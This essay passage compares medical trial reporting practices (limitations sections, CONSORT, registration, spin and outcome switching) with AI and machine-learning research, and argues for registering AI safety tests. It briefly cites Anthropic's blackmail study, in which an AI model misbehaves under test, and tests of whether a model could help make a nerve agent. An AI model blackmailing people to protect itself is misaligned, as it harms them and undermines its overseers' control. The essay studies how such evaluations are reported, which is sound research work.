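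ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* says that the abstract should "note important limitations" and that many readers will read nothing else. It also tells trial authors to include the items that the CONSORT group considers essential in an abstract. But *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) does not include limitations among those items, and neither does the updated list of 2025, so an author can follow the list without stating any limitations.

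The list does require authors to report facts from which a reader can work out some of the limitations. They should say who took part, how many people they analysed, whether patients and assessors knew who was getting which treatment, and how precise the main result is. A reader who learns that a trial had 62 patients and a wide confidence interval hardly needs to be told that the sample was small. The CONSORT group found that 250 to 300 words were enough for all the items, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave any out.

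PRISMA, the equivalent guideline for systematic reviews, is more direct. Its list for abstracts includes a brief summary of the strengths and limitations of the evidence. (In the trial by Yavchitz and colleagues, such a passage had little or no effect on clinicians.)

Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, propose that all authors end the results part of the abstract with a sentence on their one or two main limitations. They also want the conclusion to reflect how serious those limitations are, which would help a hurried reader more. *Annals of Internal Medicine* has included a limitations heading in its abstracts since 2004. Hsu and colleagues report that *The New England Journal of Medicine* does not require a subsection on limitations even in the main text, and that *JAMA* has only suggested one since 2017.

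### How many authors state limitations

ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, made the most careful count. They took the first ten eligible papers of 2007 from each of 30 medical journals, covering trials, observational studies and studies of diagnostic tests. Pairs of reviewers independently read each paper for limitations and for any sign that the authors had toned down their conclusions because of them.

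Of the 300 papers, 219 (73%) stated at least one limitation in the discussion, with a median of three, but only 16 (5.3%) stated one in the abstract. Most of those 16 could be among the ten papers from *Annals of Internal Medicine*, whose abstracts include a heading for limitations. If so, papers in the other 29 journals, which mostly had no such heading, hardly ever stated a limitation in the abstract.

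In 183 of the 219 papers that stated a limitation (84%), the authors did not temper their conclusions. In the other 36, or 12% of the whole sample, they did. Some of the limitations in the 183 papers were surely too minor to affect the conclusion, so 84% overstates the failure rate. The figure is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that readers will adjust their beliefs, because authors know their own studies best and usually did not adjust theirs. General medical journals had more papers that stated limitations than specialist journals did, but their authors were no more likely to temper the conclusions.

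Ter Riet and colleagues found that authors with industry support stated 0.65 fewer limitations on average than other authors, after adjusting for the type, size and quality of the study and the journal. Industry-supported authors also used fewer cautious words such as "may" and "suggest". Company authors at ACL and EMNLP show a similar pattern, and better funding could again partly explain it.

Puhan and colleagues had earlier found a much lower figure. Only 17% of the 400 papers they checked in leading journals contained a word referring to limitations, and none explained how a limitation could affect the conclusion. They used an automatic word search, which probably missed many limitations.

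The best newer figure comes from Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*. They used software to look for limitations in the discussion sections of 446 trial reports published in 28 journals in 2015, and found none in 33% of them. The software makes mistakes and the journals differ from those in the 2007 sample, so this does not show that authors had become less candid, but it shows no sign of progress either. Hsu and colleagues have planned a count of every original article in three leading US journals from 2002 to 2022, which should give a clearer trend.

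Limitations sections are much more common in machine learning than in medicine. Nearly all ACL and EMNLP papers include one because the conferences reject papers without it. Medical editors relied mainly on advice, and after two decades roughly 70% of papers had one.

### What reviewers and checklists add

Keserlioglu and colleagues compared each published report with the manuscript first submitted. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts with no such sentence, 63 (31%) had at least one when published. Only eight of the other 244 lost all of theirs.

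So medical reviewers seem to get authors to add caveats, although some authors might have added them without being asked. When the researchers adjusted for the journals' impact factors, the size of their editorial teams and the authors' command of English, the estimated increase fell to 0.62 sentences, with a confidence interval that included zero. The adjusted result is a weak reason to dismiss the increase, because the researchers compared each paper with an earlier version of itself.

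Reviewers got more limitations into these papers, but the language around the claims became hardly any more cautious. Keserlioglu and colleagues scored how often the discussion contained cautious words, and the scores were almost the same before and after review. In the two papers they read closely, reviewers had asked authors to tone down some statements and to be less speculative in others, and these requests may have cancelled each other out.

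There is more evidence on whether CONSORT makes reports complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review found more complete reporting in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not, on 25 of 27 checklist items. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot prove CONSORT caused the difference, since endorsing journals may have better editors or attract more careful authors.

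Two randomised experiments suggest that reporting improves when a person is assigned to check it. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* tested adding a CONSORT expert, a PhD student, to the normal review of some trial reports at a large general medical journal. Those reports became more complete on eight core items. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested two changes at another journal. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the papers, but the experiment did not show that suggesting checklists to the ordinary reviewers helped. A conference that wants better limitations sections might gain more by assigning a trained checker to each paper than by adding another question to the form.

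The evidence on abstracts is mixed. A review of ten studies found that trial abstracts improved after the CONSORT checklist for abstracts came out. But *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* found poor adherence to the checklist in leading dental journals and no improvement between 2015 and 2023.

### Spin in trials with a stated main outcome

A complete report can still mislead readers. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026) looked for spin in 71 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. All the trials began enrolling patients in 2015 or later, long after journals started to require registration.

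Two reviewers found spin in 25 of the trials (35%). It was much more common in trials whose main result was not statistically significant (14 of 22) than in those with a significant result (9 of 46). The most common type was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". In one trial, the treatment did not significantly delay the disease. Its authors attributed this to immature data and differences between the groups, and still described the treatment as an important option.

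The conclusion matched the main result in 63 of the 71 trials. Eight did not match, so at least 17 of the 25 trials with spin had a matching conclusion. A reader who checked only for that match would therefore have missed the spin in most of those 25 trials.

Studies of other diseases found similar rates of spin in trials without a significant main result. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, examined 93 such trials from six leading journals and found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts. Most of the spin in the conclusions was mild, meaning that authors acknowledged the result or expressed some doubt. In the older studies that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, the median rate of spin was about 60% for both abstracts and main texts.

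Judging spin is partly subjective, and none of these studies can measure how much there would be without CONSORT or registration. The rules clearly haven't eliminated spin, but they have made it easier to identify, because a reader who knows the main outcome can tell when authors are drawing attention to something else. In a paper on AI behaviour with 12 measures and no stated plan, a reader couldn't tell which result the authors were avoiding.

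### When the paper departs from the register

Registration also lets people check whether authors reported the outcome they had promised. In 2015 Christopher Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that compared trials' registered outcomes with their published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the main outcome.

The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, tried to get such discrepancies corrected. The team checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or published plans and reported the results in 2019. On average, authors had correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added about five undeclared outcomes per trial. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

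Some of these changes may have been sensible, and a missing secondary outcome is often unimportant, but it matters to readers that the researchers had not declared the changes. COMPare shows that outsiders can find undeclared changes without the researchers' help, but that finding them does not guarantee a correction.

Trial teams have also often failed to follow laws on posting results. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Teams had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% by the time of the check. The researchers suspected that poor enforcement was the cause.

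Funding disclosure depends more on honesty and is less reliable than it looks. Hopewell and colleagues describe a review of 200 trials from 2015, in which 89% of the papers had a funding statement. Of 54 trials that declared only non-profit funding, 26 also had undisclosed company funding. As with limitations sections at ACL, readers can learn little from a high compliance rate about what authors left out.

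### Trials and machine-learning papers compared

| | Clinical trials | Machine-learning conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| When authors disclose | Main outcome before the first participant enrols; limitations in the finished paper | Limitations in the finished paper |
| Who checks | Editors and reviewers; anyone can compare the paper with the register | Organisers check that the section or checklist is there; reviewers judge its content |
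| Can an outsider detect an omission? | Often, if authors drop or change an outcome; seldom, if they omit a weakness | Seldom, unless someone repeats the experiment or the authors release their full records |
| What the abstract must say | CONSORT lists participants, numbers, main result, harms, registration and funding; a few journals require limitations | No compulsory caveat; NeurIPS expects important limitations in the abstract or introduction |
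| Sanction | Journals can refuse unregistered trials; some laws allow fines for missing results | Rejection for a missing section or checklist, but rarely for a vague one |

The main difference is that a limitations section depends on the author's candour, while registration lets other people check for omissions. If the bookkeeping researchers had registered both runs and then published only the 38 hidden errors, anyone could have looked up the plan and asked what happened to the second run. Without a register, there would be no public record of that run.

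Registration would not have helped if the researchers had never thought of deleting the sentence about the client. The register would have matched the paper exactly, and the most important caveat would still be missing. Registration exposes results that researchers leave out, but someone still has to notice the study's weaknesses and write them down.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Much AI safety research is exploratory. Researchers try different prompts and scenarios to see what a model does, and often do not know in advance which behaviour will be interesting, so they have no single outcome to register. Forcing them to invent one would mostly add paperwork. They could still separate what they planned from what they tried later, as trial reports should under CONSORT. They could also register a second experiment to confirm what they found. Anthropic's blackmail study would have suited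 this approach, because it extended a test that the company had already reported.

If researchers exploring a model's behavior build 40 scenarios and the model misbehaves in one, readers should also know about the other 39. Medical registers reveal unpublished trials, and a register of safety tests could do the same for scenarios in which the model did not misbehave.

However, registration is easier to cheat in machine learning. A large drug trial takes years, costs a median of $21.4 million by one estimate that Hopewell and colleagues cite, and leaves records at every hospital involved. An AI researcher can run 100 prompts in an afternoon, pick the one with the most dramatic result, register it as a plan and run it again the next day. But because such experiments are quick and inexpensive, other researchers with access to the same model can repeat them, which is seldom practical in medicine.

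Models also change faster than drugs. A pill tested in 2020 contains the same substance today, while a company may update or withdraw an AI model before a study of it appears. This is a reason to record the exact version and test date, but a weak argument against registration, which doesn't have to take long. If the model changed during the study, the researchers could note the change, as a clinical trial team would.

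The last difference is how directly the results affect people. Doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of trials, and participants take a risk, both of which help justify legal duties and fines. Few machine-learning papers lead to a decision in that way, but the tests companies run before releasing a model can. Such a test can address a definite question, such as whether the model can help a novice make a nerve agent, and a company may release the model because the answer is no. These tests resemble trials more closely than most conference papers do, yet companies usually publish them outside conferences and journals. Companies may have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but they could file the plan privately with a third party and publish the rest.

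### Adapting the rules to AI

Medical researchers have extended their reporting guidelines to AI. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items for trials of treatments that involve an AI system. Authors should state which version of the system they used, how people worked with it and what errors it made. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, has 19 main items for studies of language models in health care. Both are advice about reporting, and neither covers safety research outside medicine.

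More general proposals for AI evaluations follow the same model. Under VERSIO-AI, journals would reject papers that omit certain test conditions. STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, sets out what companies should report about their tests for dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. These standards would give readers more of the facts they need to judge a claim, but they apply to the finished report, so they don't provide an earlier record to compare it with.

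Machine-learning researchers have tried such records. At NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, authors submitted a plan for review before running their experiments. The main conference has not adopted this practice.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came closer to requiring a prior record from companies. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results when they release a new model. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. Outsiders can therefore compare what a company said it would do with what it later reports. But the framework describes general methods, so it is much less specific than a register entry that names one outcome and the date the team will measure it.
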